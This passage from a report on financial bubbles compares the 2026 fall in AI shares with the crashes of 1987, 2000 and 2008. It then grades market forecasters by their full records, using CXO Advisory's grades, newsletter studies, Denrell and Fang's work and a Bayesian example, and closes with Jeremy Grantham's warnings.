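2. List all the earlier cases with the same features, including those that did not crash.
3. Write down, with a date, what would count against the comparison.

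The second step often settles the matter. *The Nasdaq-100 Is Doing Something It Did Only in 2000 and 2018* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, had fallen 10% from a record three times in 2026. It had done so in only two earlier years, 2000 and 2018. The index lost another third in 2001 but gained 38% in 2019. A comparison with 2000 alone would be alarming, but the two earlier cases had opposite outcomes.

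Rankings by month deserve similar caution. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported on 27 November that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008. This ranking compares only how far prices fell in November and doesn't identify any cause that 2026 shares with the banking crisis.

### AI shares and 1999: the case for a likeness

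Investors disagree about whether AI shares in 2026 resemble technology shares around the dot-com peak, and part of the argument is about the fall so far. In Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn quotes the columnist Justin Fox, who dates the peak of most US indices to early October and thinks the long rise that began in 2009 may be over. By 2 November, the Nasdaq 100 was 10% below its peak and the S&P 500 was 4% below, according to Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 closed at 7,297 and the Nasdaq Composite at 24,187 on 4 December.

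*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, *Wall Street Journal*, 22 November 2026) compares how far seven technology companies had dropped from their highs by the end of 2000 and by late November 2026.

| | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
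| Average | 52% | 51% |

The average falls in 2000 and 2026 are almost identical, but the companies that fell furthest in 2000 were not the ones that fell furthest in 2026 (the correlation is −0.24, which cannot be distinguished from zero with only seven companies). Mackintosh also chose firms that still exist, which leaves out the dot-com companies that failed. Still, falls of this size mean that many AI investors have already been through a crash by the 40% standard. Nvidia was 26% below its peak on 5 November and 48% below about two weeks later.

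Both declines were narrow, whereas in 1987 and in Japan nearly everything fell together. Investors moved into other industries, which limited the S&P 500's loss to almost 15% from its high to the end of 2000 and to 12% when Mackintosh wrote. Shares of utilities and of household-goods makers each rose by more than 40% in 2000, and health-care shares gained 24% from late April 2026. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell 1.5% although more of its shares rose than fell, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

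The rise before the peak was less like that of the late 1990s. If the S&P 500 was down 12% around 20 November and closed at 7,298 on the 27th after a week of gains, its high cannot have been much above 8,300. That is less than 50% above its level two years earlier and less than double its level five years earlier. At its March 2000 peak, the index had risen 38% in two years and tripled in five.

#### Valuations and expectations

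Chinn notes that CAPE was still very high on 20 November, as it was in 2000. Owen Lamont, who made the 70% bubble call, compares expectations instead. He calculated that since 1985 analysts have on average forecast earnings growth of 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, while actual growth was about 7% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’*). Over five years, 13% a year raises earnings by 84% and 7% by 40%, so a company with the average shortfall would end up earning about a quarter less than forecast. Lamont draws on research by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, who find that investors become too optimistic after earnings have been growing well.

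Analysts have overestimated earnings in both good and bad decades, so an average overestimate does not show that today's market resembles 1999. The comparison depends on whether forecasts are unusually far above what companies are likely to earn, which becomes clear only when they report their earnings.

#### New listings and borrowing

Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida estimates that all 476 listings of 1999 together raised about $65 billion. But the S&P 500 is now about five times as high as it was at the end of 1999, so Anthropic's offering was smaller relative to the market. It was also the offering of a single company with large revenue. In 1999, the average new share rose by about 70% on its first day, which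 suggests that the rush to buy was much broader then.

The mechanism most often proposed for AI involves borrowing. In his 1978 book *Manias, Panics, and Crashes*, the economist Charles Kindleberger found a recurring pattern in centuries of financial history, according to NPR's *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?* (2026). In Wang and Chen's summary, a new technology or other change creates opportunities for profit, investors borrow more to pursue them, speculators join in, and financial distress follows. For AI, the borrowed money pays for chips and data centres, whose owners expect to repay it from future sales.

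In November, the Bank of England found much of this pattern in the financing of AI. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes that financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. "Circular" refers to money that passes between companies in the boom, such as when a chipmaker invests in a customer that then buys its chips. The Bank expects the largest cloud-computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. It puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, reported on 1 October that the Bank counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued so far that year. That figure must cover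 more borrowers or more kinds of debt than the $305 billion.

Whether the debt is dangerous depends on whether the investment pays. Wang and Chen give a simple condition:

yearly AI revenue ≥ C/L + O + rK

where C is the amount spent on equipment, L the number of years the equipment lasts, O the running costs, K the capital tied up and r the return that investors require. They cite a Goldman Sachs model that implies AI investment of about $765 billion in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years and investors require 10%, that one year's spending needs 153 + 76.5, or about $230 billion of revenue a year, before electricity and staff. If the chips are obsolete after three years, it needs about $330 billion. The calculation is rough, since buildings last longer than chips and some AI spending earns its return through existing products. But it shows how much depends on L, which nobody can yet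 observe.

Telecom companies failed a similar test after 2000. They had borrowed to lay optical cable, which eventually proved useful, but too late for many of the people who had financed it.

#### Dalio's argument

Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund firm Bridgewater, told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that the market was at a similar point in its cycle to 1998 or 1999. He said that prices were high and that interest rates might rise. He has since said that a bubble bursts when people who are rich on paper have to sell assets to raise cash, for example to repay debts or pay taxes.

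The second half of this argument has become more relevant, because the ten-year Treasury yield was 5.02% on 4 December 2026 and traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate increase the following week at about 95%. But an investor would need to know which year Dalio meant by "1998 or 1999". Someone who bought the Nasdaq at the start of 1998 had more than tripled their money by the peak, while someone who bought at the end of 1999 had gained 24%.

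### The case against

The main argument against the resemblance is that AI companies have real customers. Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion in the quarter ending in spring 2026, with $75.2 billion of it from data centres. The hedge fund investor Gavin Baker calls the leading companies "extraordinarily real businesses" (Richmond, 2026, *Hedge Fund Investor Says Today's AI Boom Is 'Nothing' Compared to 1999*). He considers 2021 a closer match than the dot-com years.

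Two of the claims in Richmond's article exaggerate the contrast. One of Baker's podcast co-hosts claimed that shares of CMGI, an internet company, had risen a thousandfold within six months, to $2,000, and that the company had closed two years later. The shares peaked at about $163, and the company survived under another name. Richmond also writes that the VIX, an index of expected volatility, routinely exceeded 40 as the dot-com boom unwound in 1999 and 2000, but it did not close above 40 in either year.

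Real revenue did not protect shareholders in 2000 either. Cisco, which made the equipment that carried internet traffic, was highly profitable and increased its sales by 55% in the year to July 2000. Its shares, which had sold for more than 100 times earnings, then lost almost 90% and did not regain their peak until December 2025. Nvidia's sales also depend on whether its customers are willing to keep investing, so they are only indirect evidence that people will pay enough for AI itself. Wang and Chen add that buyers may order twice as much as they need during a shortage, which makes demand look stronger than it is until supplies improve.

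The price paid for each dollar of profit is therefore a better comparison than whether companies make profits, and it gives sceptics of the 1999 comparison stronger evidence. Chinn finds that forward price-earnings ratios, which divide the price by the profits analysts expect, had fallen sharply by November for the seven giant technology companies known as the Magnificent 7. The technology sector's ratio fell by about 42% in a year, according to *Wie nach Dotcom-Blase und Finanzkrise* (2026), an article on the German site finanzen.net. For the ratio to fall that much, earnings would have had to rise by 72% if share prices had not changed, or by 38% if prices had fallen by 20%.

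But a ratio that uses forecast profits is only as reliable as the forecasts. CAPE has the opposite weakness, because a recent jump in earnings barely affects it, even though the jump may last. The same market can therefore look expensive on CAPE and much cheaper on forecast profits.

News in early December somewhat weakened the optimists' case. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December after a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. One flat quarter at one company does not show whether the industry's investment will pay off, and the Associated Press noted that day that US companies' profits were generally good.

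An investor can reject the comparison with 1999, as Baker does, and still expect heavy losses. In Baker's preferred comparison, the Nasdaq Composite fell by 36% between November 2021 and December 2022 as interest rates rose, although it regained its peak in early 2024. Baker warned in June 2026 that a 10 to 20% fall in the market could mean falls of 30 to 40% in the most volatile AI shares. By late November the S&P 500 had fallen 12%, and six of Mackintosh's seven companies had fallen by more than 40%.

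*Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, 2026) describes research that similarly concludes that a severe correction is possible whether today's prices are rational or speculative. This fits Pástor and Veronesi's account of the dot-com years, in which prices can crash even if investors made no mistake.

### The rival comparison with 2008

Some features of AI finance recall the banking crisis of 2008 more than the dot-com crash. According to the Bank of England, much of the borrowing runs through special-purpose companies, which hyperscalers support with leases and guarantees, so outsiders struggle to tell who owes what. Before 2008, banks also held mortgage risks in separate entities that did not appear in their main accounts.

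The 2008 crisis became so severe because banks and similar lenders had financed long-term loans with money they had to repay within days or weeks. When doubts about mortgages spread, their creditors refused to renew this funding, forcing them to sell whatever they could. Americans owed more than $10 trillion on their homes at the time. In AI, hyperscalers owe or have committed to pay $4 trillion, which is also a very large sum. But these companies have big profits from other businesses, and Wang and Chen do not regard household debt as the main danger. If AI disappoints, shareholders would bear much of the loss.

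Evidence from November supports this distinction so far. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week. According to Morningstar, the Bank found that some hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but that other markets were little affected. Indebted investors selling into a falling market is closer to what happened in 1987 than in 2008. However, the Bank warns that a larger shock might force such investors to sell government bonds too, and it expects AI companies to borrow more in 2027, including through private credit. The comparison with 2008 could therefore become more accurate as the debt grows.

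### Greenwood's reading and a verdict by segment

Robin Greenwood, whose industry screen produced the 53% crash rate, applied its warning signs to AI for NPR's Planet Money in January 2026. Guo (2026), in *Are we in an AI bubble?*, reports that AI shares looked expensive, but less so than in the dot-com boom, and that volatility had increased in parts of the market. Acceleration was mostly missing, since shares of companies such as Microsoft and Meta were rising but not at an increasing rate. Greenwood concluded that "we're early bubble".

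Comparing today's market only with 1999 leaves out booms that turned out differently. Guo lists several that did not crash within two years, including aircraft shares in the 1950s, entertainment shares in the 1960s and health care in the 1970s. Wang and Chen give cloud computing as a more recent technology whose leading companies became durably profitable.

Greenwood judged several signs together but gave no crash probability or date, so the falls of 2026 neither confirm nor refute that judgement. It also described the market in January. Chip shares rose until June and then fell, which will have changed at least the volatility and acceleration signs.

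Wang and Chen argued in May 2026 that "AI" is too broad a category for a single verdict. They judge chipmakers and large cloud companies to have the most support from actual revenue. They see more danger in private AI developers with very high valuations, software firms that add little to somebody else's model, and speculative data-centre projects. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics".

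The division is sensible, because the layers have different customers, costs and debts. But Wang and Chen review existing evidence without making new estimates, and a claim that some segments are in a bubble is hard to disprove unless it names them and sets a limit on price or revenue. Chipmakers, which they thought better supported, then had some of the largest falls on Mackintosh's list. An investor therefore could not use their ranking of segments to decide which shares were safe to hold. The falls do not refute Wang and Chen, since a price can drop below fundamental value as well as towards it.

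### What would count against each comparison

As of 4 December 2026, nobody knows how the episode will end, so supporters of each comparison can still commit to limits in advance. The limits below are examples, with the end of 2028 as the deadline.

| Comparison | Shared mechanism | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Forced selling deepens a moderate fall | AI shares stay far below their 2026 peaks after the selling has stopped |
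| 1999–2000 | Investment outruns the revenue needed to pay for it | AI revenue covers equipment, running costs and the required return, and hyperscalers invest more than in 2026 |
| 2008 | Losses spread through lenders that depend on short-term money | AI borrowers default on a large scale and banks and credit markets keep working normally |

A price limit would have to be separate, because share prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to any of these mechanisms. Someone who expects the Nasdaq Composite to fall another 40% from its 4 December close is forecasting a level below about 14,500.

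## Grade forecasters on all their forecasts

Anyone can grade a forecast that gives a price and a date. On 3 January 2015 the strategist Tom Lee predicted that the S&P 500 would stand at 2,325 a year later, and it closed at 2,012. Anyone can also grade a forecast without a date if it specifies which of two levels an index will reach first. In July 2013 the economist Terry Burnham predicted that the Dow would drop to 5,000 before it topped 20,000. It passed 20,000 in January 2017 and had not been below 14,700 in the meantime. Both examples come from *Do Financial Gurus Produce Reliable Forecasts?* by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues.

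One wrong forecast doesn't make someone a bad forecaster, and one right forecast doesn't make someone a good one. To grade a person rather than a forecast, a grader has to

1. collect every forecast the person made, from an archive that nobody has tidied up afterwards,
2. decide over which period to judge each one,
3. fix how far the market must move for the forecast to count as right, and
4. work out what somebody without any skill would have scored under the same rules.

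### CXO Advisory's first study

Between 2005 and 2012, the research firm CXO Advisory collected 6,582 forecasts of the US stock market by 68 people. Some came from archives, so the oldest dates from the end of 1998. According to the final *Guru Grades* report, the firm used only free, public forecasts and looked for people who had made at least 20 or so reasonably independent ones over two years. It left out forecasts that were too vague to grade. If a forecaster gave no period, the firm used the time between that person's commentaries, so it judged a weekly columnist on the following week.

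Because shares usually rise, CXO Advisory counted a bullish call as right only if the market beat its usual return, which it put at about 0.1% for a week, 0.6% for a month, 2% for three months, 4% for six months and 8% for a year. If someone was bullish about the next six months and the S&P 500 gained 1%, the call counted as wrong. If a forecast was partly right and partly wrong, CXO counted it once as right and once as wrong.

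The forecasts were right 46.9% of the time, and the average forecaster's accuracy was 47.4%. Individual accuracy ranged from 21% to 68%, and only eight forecasters reached 60%.

That looks slightly worse than tossing a coin. If the 6,582 forecasts had been independent, 46.9% would be about five standard errors below 50%, too far to blame on bad luck. But forecasts are not independent when a columnist repeats the same six-month outlook every week. If the sample were equivalent to only a tenth as many independent forecasts, the gap would be 1.6 standard errors, which luck could explain. CXO Advisory adds that some forecasters may care more about attention than accuracy, and that its own grading may have been biased against the forecasters.

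Luck matters even more for the ranking. The top scorer, David Nassar, was right in 68% of 44 forecasts. Kiplinger's *Which Market Gurus Get It Right the Most?* notes that he made all of them in 18 months between 2004 and 2006, when he wrote a column. If 68 people each made 44 forecasts by tossing a coin, the chance that at least one would score that well is slightly more than half. Ken Fisher, in second place, was right in 66% of 120 forecasts. Coin tossing would hardly ever produce that score, but overlapping forecasts might, as might forecasting mostly in one direction that happened to suit the market.

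Some grades also depend on the day from which a forecast is measured. Jason Kelly complained to CXO Advisory that it had started measuring a call for a rally a day late, because the article appeared on 24 February 2009 in Japan, when it was still the 23rd in the United States. Correcting the start date changed a five-day loss of 9.9% to one of 5.7%. The call was wrong either way, but a change that large could reverse the grade of a closer call.

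### What a fixed stance scores

The firm has since started a second study, covering forecasts made from 2022 onward. CXO Advisory's *Guru Grades* (2026) rated 42% of 1,222 forecasts as right as of 2 December 2026. Under the same rules, predicting "stocks will go higher" on each of those dates would have been right 62% of the time.

The gap between 42% and 62% comes largely from stance, a forecaster's usual direction. CXO Advisory calculates that stance alone scored 62% for bullish calls and 23% for bearish ones. A forecaster with no sense of timing, a share b of whose calls are bullish, should therefore score about

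62% × b + 23% × (1 − b)

The formula separates people whose scores look alike:

| Forecaster | Calls | Bullish calls | Score expected from stance | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Yardeni | 51 | 78% | 53% | 71% |
| Tom Lee | 74 | 93% | 59% | 43% |
| Gary Kaltbaum | 139 | 49% | 42% | 42% |
| Lance Roberts | 40 | 18% | 30% | 40% |

CXO Advisory gives both Lee and Roberts a D. Lee was bullish almost all the time in a rising market, yet he did much worse than a permanent optimist would have. Roberts did better than expected for someone who was mostly bearish.

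The 21 people with enough forecasts to grade made 1,046 calls, about 47% of them bullish. The same calculation gives an expected score of 41% for that mix of calls without any skill at timing, which matches the group's actual score.

Yardeni beat the expected score by the widest margin. A forecaster with the same mix of calls and no skill would do as well about 1% of the time. But among 21 such forecasters, the chance that at least one would do as well is nearly one in five, and higher if their calls overlap. The result is a reason to keep following Yardeni's record but not yet strong evidence of skill.

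A low score can thus mean little more than that a forecaster was bearish while prices rose. Jeremy Grantham, for example, was right in 19% of 52 calls and was never bullish. Someone who is bearish for five years while the market rises by half has still been wrong for five years, and investors who listened missed the gains. But this is a different fault from bad timing, and the same forecasts would score well in a long decline.

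CXO Advisory also tracks its forecasters' current views on a scale from 0 (totally bearish) to 100 (totally bullish). In early December 2026, those with a grade of A or B averaged 63, and those with a D or F averaged 44. Because of the stance effect, this gap is weak evidence that shares will rise. The first group earned its grades partly by being bullish in a rising market.

### Eight people graded twice

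Eight people have a grade in both studies.

| Forecaster | Score in the first study | Score since 2022 | Expected from stance since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda Schurman | 41% | 50% | 37% |
| Louis Navellier | 60% | 46% | 58% |
| Gary Kaltbaum | 53% | 42% | 42% |
| Bob Doll | 55% | 41% | 39% |
| Marc Faber | 45% | 29% | 28% |
| Steve Saville | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Jeremy Grantham | 44% | 19% | 23% |
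| Steven Jon Kaplan | 32% | 14% | 24% |

Their average fell from 44% to 33%. The S&P 500 gained only about 16% in total from the end of 1998 to the end of 2012, so a bearish forecaster had many chances to be right. Since the end of 2021 it has gained about 50%. The grading rules may also have changed.

People who scored well in the first study tended to score well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64, apparently because they kept the same stance rather than because they had lasting skill. Once we subtract the score that each person's stance would have earned since 2022, the correlation drops to about zero (−0.04). Eight people are too few to prove this, since even a correlation of 0.64 arises by chance about one time in eleven.

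### Weighting forecasts by horizon and detail

CXO Advisory counts a forecast for next week as heavily as one for next year. *Evaluation and Ranking of Market Forecasters*, by Bailey and colleagues (*Journal of Investment Management*, 2018), regrades the first study's data with two weights for each forecast.

- **Horizon, w_t.** A forecast for up to a month gets 0.25, up to three months 0.5, up to nine months 0.75, and anything longer 1. A forecast with no stated period normally gets 0.25.
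- **Specificity, w_s.** A forecast gets 1 if an investor could act on it alone ("the market will experience a correction") and 0.5 if not ("the market will be volatile in the next few days").

The forecaster's accuracy is then

(sum of w_t × w_s over the correct forecasts) / (sum of w_t × w_s over all forecasts)

Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts and gets eight right:

| Forecasts | Result | Weight of each | Total weight |
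|---|---|---|---|
| Six specific ones for the next month | Right | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Two vague ones for the next month | Right | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Two specific ones for the next year | Wrong | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 |

The plain score is 80%, but the weighted one is 1.75/3.75, or 47%, because the two forecasts that mattered most were wrong.

With these weights, 62% of the forecasters did worse than before and 38% did better. CXO Advisory's founder, Steve LeCompte, notes in *Guru Re-grades* that the average forecaster moved 4.6 places in the ranking. Bailey and colleagues conclude that some forecasters did very well but most were not significantly better or worse than chance.

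The weighting discourages undated warnings, which count a quarter as much as one-year forecasts, but it also lets a few long-term forecasts decide a score, so luck plays a larger part. The new leader is John Buckingham, whose score rises from 59% to 79% based on 17 forecasts. The test of specificity is also lenient, since it can accept a "correction" with no size or date, which would fail the standard for a checkable crash call.

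A computer program assigned the weights by looking for keywords such as "soon". When Bailey and colleagues graded 14 of the forecasters by hand, the program's scores differed from theirs by about 8% on average. They had tuned the keywords on those same 14 people, so the error for the other 54 was probably larger.

Neither method measures how wrong a forecast was. Nir Kaissar, whose analysis Bailey and colleagues summarise, compared Wall Street strategists' average year-end forecasts for the S&P 500 with its actual level from 1999 to 2016. The correlation was 0.76, but series that both rise over time often correlate by chance. The strategists overestimated the index by an average of 26% in 2000, 2001 and 2002, and by 64% in 2008. A forecast of no change for 2008 would have been about 63% too high.

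### Grading by money: 237 newsletters

In Scott Sumner's Bitcoin example, a forecaster was right almost every time and still cost followers money. A forecaster can also be wrong most of the time and leave followers better off. Suppose shares gain 5% in each of four quarters and lose 30% in the fifth. A forecaster who is bearish throughout is right only 20% of the time. Yet $100 left in shares ends up as $85, so a follower who holds cash does better, even without interest.

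John Graham and Campbell Harvey avoided this problem by calculating what a follower would have earned. *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* (1994) covers 237 newsletter strategies between June 1980 and December 1992. Each strategy told readers how to split their money between the stock market and cash. The database kept newsletters that later closed. Only 13 of the 237 lasted for the whole period, so a study of the survivors alone would have left out most of the failures.

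For each strategy, Graham and Harvey did the following:

1. They built the portfolio that a reader would have held each month, and subtracted trading costs.
2. They measured how much its returns varied.
3. They built a second portfolio with a fixed mix of shares and Treasury bills that varied by the same amount.
4. They compared the two returns.

If a newsletter's portfolio was half as volatile as the S&P 500, for instance, they compared it with a portfolio that always held about half shares and half bills. This removes most of the stance effect, because it compares a cautious newsletter with an equally cautious investor who never tries to time the market.

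Of the 237 strategies, 200 (84%) earned less than the fixed mix. An equally weighted portfolio of all the newsletters returned 10.9% a year after costs, against 15.8% for the S&P 500. About 3.4 percentage points of the 4.9-point gap came from holding less in shares during a strong market, and the other 1.5 came from badly timed trades and trading costs.

Changes in the recommended mix followed the same pattern. Before the market rose, 58% of newsletters tended to increase their readers' holdings of shares, compared with 53% before it fell. Disagreement among the newsletters was more useful than their advice, because share prices tended to become more volatile when their recommendations diverged.

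A few strategies did very well, but they would have been hard to choose beforehand. One of Bob Nurock's seven portfolios in the database returned 22.5% a year from 1980 to 1990, but another lost 11.8% a year. An adviser who runs several portfolios can advertise whichever one has done best.

Graham and Harvey also checked whether success lasted. They adjusted each strategy to match the S&P 500's volatility and counted how often it beat the index after a run of good or bad years.

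| Length of the run | Chance of beating the index again after good years | Chance of falling short again after bad years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 37% | 68% |
| Two years | 48% | 67% |
| Three years | 45% | 71% |
| Four years | 55% | 76% |

They conclude that winners rarely win again and losers often lose again. This is partly because most strategies fell short in most years. The chance of beating the index was 37% after a good year and 32% after a bad one, so a single year's result was little help in predicting the next. Longer runs seem to be more informative, but few strategies had long winning runs.

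Later studies are slightly more favorable to the newsletters. In *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (1997), Graham and Harvey examined 326 strategies from 1983 to 1995 and again found no skill in the group as a whole, but thought that newsletters on a hot streak might provide valuable information. *Surprising news about market timing* reports that Alok Kumar and Vicente Pons studied newsletters' timing signals from 1980 to 2001 and found that some timed the market successfully. So a few forecasters may be skilled, but a reader needs a long record to identify them.

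### Why a spectacular hit can be a bad sign

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be evidence of poor judgement rather than skill. Extreme events are rare, so a sensible forecaster who sees signs of one will usually still predict something more ordinary. Most extreme predictions, including most of the correct ones, therefore come from people who "overreact to signals", as Fang puts it in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

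An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Each year, two kinds of forecaster receive equally accurate signals, each equal to the true outcome plus an error. The error varies as much as the outcome does, so on average half of any unusual signal is real, and the best forecast is half the signal. Careful forecasters predict that half, while overreacting ones predict the whole signal. An outcome counts as extreme if it is more than two standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 44 years.

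| | Careful | Overreacting |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes correctly predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Predictions of an extreme that came true | 61% | 18% |
| Average error, in standard deviations of the outcome | 0.56 | 0.80 |

If forecasters who overreact are as common as those who don't, about nine in ten of the people who correctly predict an extreme outcome are overreacting, and their forecasts are worse overall.

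The conclusion depends on everyone having equally good information. If a few people had much better information than the rest, they could predict extremes often and accurately, and a correct extreme forecast would count in their favour. We would need data to tell whether such people exist.

Denrell and Fang report two laboratory experiments and a study of professional forecasts. In the experiments, people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, according to *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013). The study used *The Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economists, who had predicted interest rates and inflation. The analyst with the most correct predictions of unusual outcomes, six, also had the worst record overall, missing the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

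Denrell's best-known example is the economist Sung Won Sohn. In the last survey of the period, Sohn came closest by predicting high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. In the two previous surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

A critic on the investment blog Daily Speculations objects that the survey data cover only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, although much more was available. The critic also objects to how extreme forecasts were measured. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast, and found a correlation of 0.53 between how often people made extreme forecasts and how large their errors were. The critic argues that this correlation is almost automatic, because anyone who often strays far from the average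 will usually be far from the outcome as well.

The objection to the sample is fair. Three years of quarterly forecasts contain few independent surprises, and the 41.5% figure describes one person. The study also covers interest rates and inflation rather than share prices, so it does not directly test people who predict crashes. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because the built-in link between bold forecasts and large errors is part of Denrell and Fang's point. But because of that link, the correlation does not show whether a hit is a bad sign among equally bold forecasters. Testing that would require comparing forecasters who made the same number of extreme predictions, and among those, the ones with more hits could well be the better forecasters.

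Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. Forecasters' incentives make flukes common. LeCompte describes a theoretical paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler (2007) in which forecasters who are rewarded for beating rivals do better by stating more extreme probabilities than the evidence supports. A forecaster who is 60% sure of a crash will seldom stand out by saying 60%, but will stand out by saying 95% if the crash comes.

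### What one hit is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a hit should change a reader's opinion. All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 forecasters,

- 50 are skilled, and warn before 60% of crashes and in 10% of quiet years,
- 50 warn every year, and
- 900 warn at random, in 2% of years.

When a crash comes, an average of 30 skilled forecasters have warned of it, along with all 50 of those who always warn and 18 of the random ones. Of these 98 forecasters, only 31% are skilled. A correct call raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 5% to 31%, but the forecaster is still more likely to be one who always warns.

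Now suppose two quiet years follow and the forecaster gives no warning in either. This rules out everyone who always warns. Of the 30 skilled forecasters, 81% stay silent in both years (0.9 × 0.9), which leaves about 24. Of the 18 random ones, 96% stay silent in both, which leaves about 17. The chance that the forecaster is skilled is now 24.3/(24.3 + 17.3), or 58%.

The same method works for other records:

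| Record | Skilled | Always warns | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| One hit | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| One hit, then warnings in two quiet years | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| One hit, then silence in two quiet years | 58% | 0% | 42% |
| Two hits, quiet years unknown | 26% | 73% | 1% |
| Two hits and silence in two quiet years | 98% | 0% | 2% |

If the reader doesn't know what a forecaster said in the quiet years, a second correct crash call lowers the chance that the forecaster is skilled from 31% to 26%. It rules out nearly all the random forecasters but none of those who always warn, so their share grows the most. If the forecaster is known to have given no warning in two quiet years, the second correct call raises the chance of skill from 58% to 98%. Denrell's remark about two bold predictions is therefore right for a forecaster whose record in quiet years is unknown and,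 on these numbers, wrong for one who stayed silent when there was nothing to warn about.

Silent years help identify skilled forecasters mainly by ruling out people who always warn, and one silent year is enough for that. In this example, further silent years slightly lower the chance that a forecaster is skilled, because skilled forecasters raise more false alarms than random ones. After ten silent years and no other crash, that chance would fall to 42%.

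The results also depend on how common skill is. If only 10 of the 1,000 forecasters were skilled and 940 warned at random, a forecaster with one hit would have an 8% chance of being skilled, and two silent years would raise that to 21%. The newsletters Graham and Harvey studied suggest that skill is rare, so the lower figures may be closer to the truth.

Real forecasters don't fall neatly into three types, and crashes are so infrequent that few people have the chance to call two. Quiet years are much more common. Someone who became famous for a warning in 1987 has since had 39 years to warn or stay silent.

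## The full records of investors known for calling a crash

Elaine Garzarelli, Robert Prechter and Marc Faber became famous for their warnings before the crash of October 1987. Jeremy Grantham and John Hussman became famous for warnings before the crashes of 2000 and 2008, and Michael Burry for betting against American mortgages. All six kept making forecasts, so readers can compare their famous calls with their later ones.

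### Jeremy Grantham's warnings

Grantham co-founded the Boston investment firm GMO in 1977. He calls a market a bubble when its inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. His main warnings are listed here, each with the closing level of the index it concerned.

| Date | Statement or action | Index | Further rise to the peak | Lowest point in the next two years, compared with the call |
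|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1987 | Had sold all Japanese shares | Nikkei 21,564 | +80% | −2% |
| End of 1997 | Had sold US shares | S&P 500 970 | +57% | −4% |
| January 2000 | Predicted a crash in technology shares | Nasdaq about 4,000 | +26% | −64% |
| April 2007 | "Global bubble" | S&P 500 about 1,480 | +6% | −54% |
| June 2020 | Told clients to sell US shares | S&P 500 about 3,100 | +55% | Never lower |
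| 5 January 2021 | "Epic bubble" | S&P 500 3,727 | +29% | −4% |
| 20 January 2022 | "Superbubble" | S&P 500 4,483 | Peak already past | −20% |

GMO sold its Japanese shares when they cost more than 40 times earnings, against a previous record of 25, and the ratio then rose to 65. Grantham (2021), in *Waiting for the Last Dance*, admits that GMO was three years early. But GMO also stayed out until three years after the peak, when the Nikkei was about a fifth lower than at the end of 1987, and made money overall. In Morningstar's 2026 podcast interview, *Jeremy Grantham*, he said GMO trailed the benchmark by 10 percentage points a year while it waited. No client left over it, because foreign shares were rising so fast that even a portfolio without Japan did well.

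American clients were less patient in the late 1990s. GMO lost half of its asset-allocation business, which decides how to divide money among markets. 金融界's *GMO传奇大佬格兰桑犀利发问* (2026), a Chinese report of a talk by Grantham, says the firm's total assets fell from $30 billion to $20 billion while its rivals grew from $30 billion to $50 billion. None of the clients who left at the market's peak came back.

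Small decisions also lowered returns. GMO's *Shades of 2000* (2019) describes a rule against buying any share on momentum if its price was more than 25 times GMO's estimate of its value. The rule excluded only one company, America Online, but this reduced one GMO strategy's 1999 return by more than a percentage point.

#### The crash of 2008 and the advice to buy

Grantham's best run of calls began in 2007. According to a news report reprinted by the blog Where Is Ze Moola (2009), he spoke of a "global bubble" in April and said in July that he had never been more bearish. In January 2008, with the S&P 500 about 15% below its peak, he told investors to "move to cash", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cash is a bear market necessity* (2008). His firm, GMO, managed $157 billion by then. In July 2008 he advised selling everything possible, especially emerging markets, and he said in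 Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that the emerging-market index fell by 50% in the next four months.

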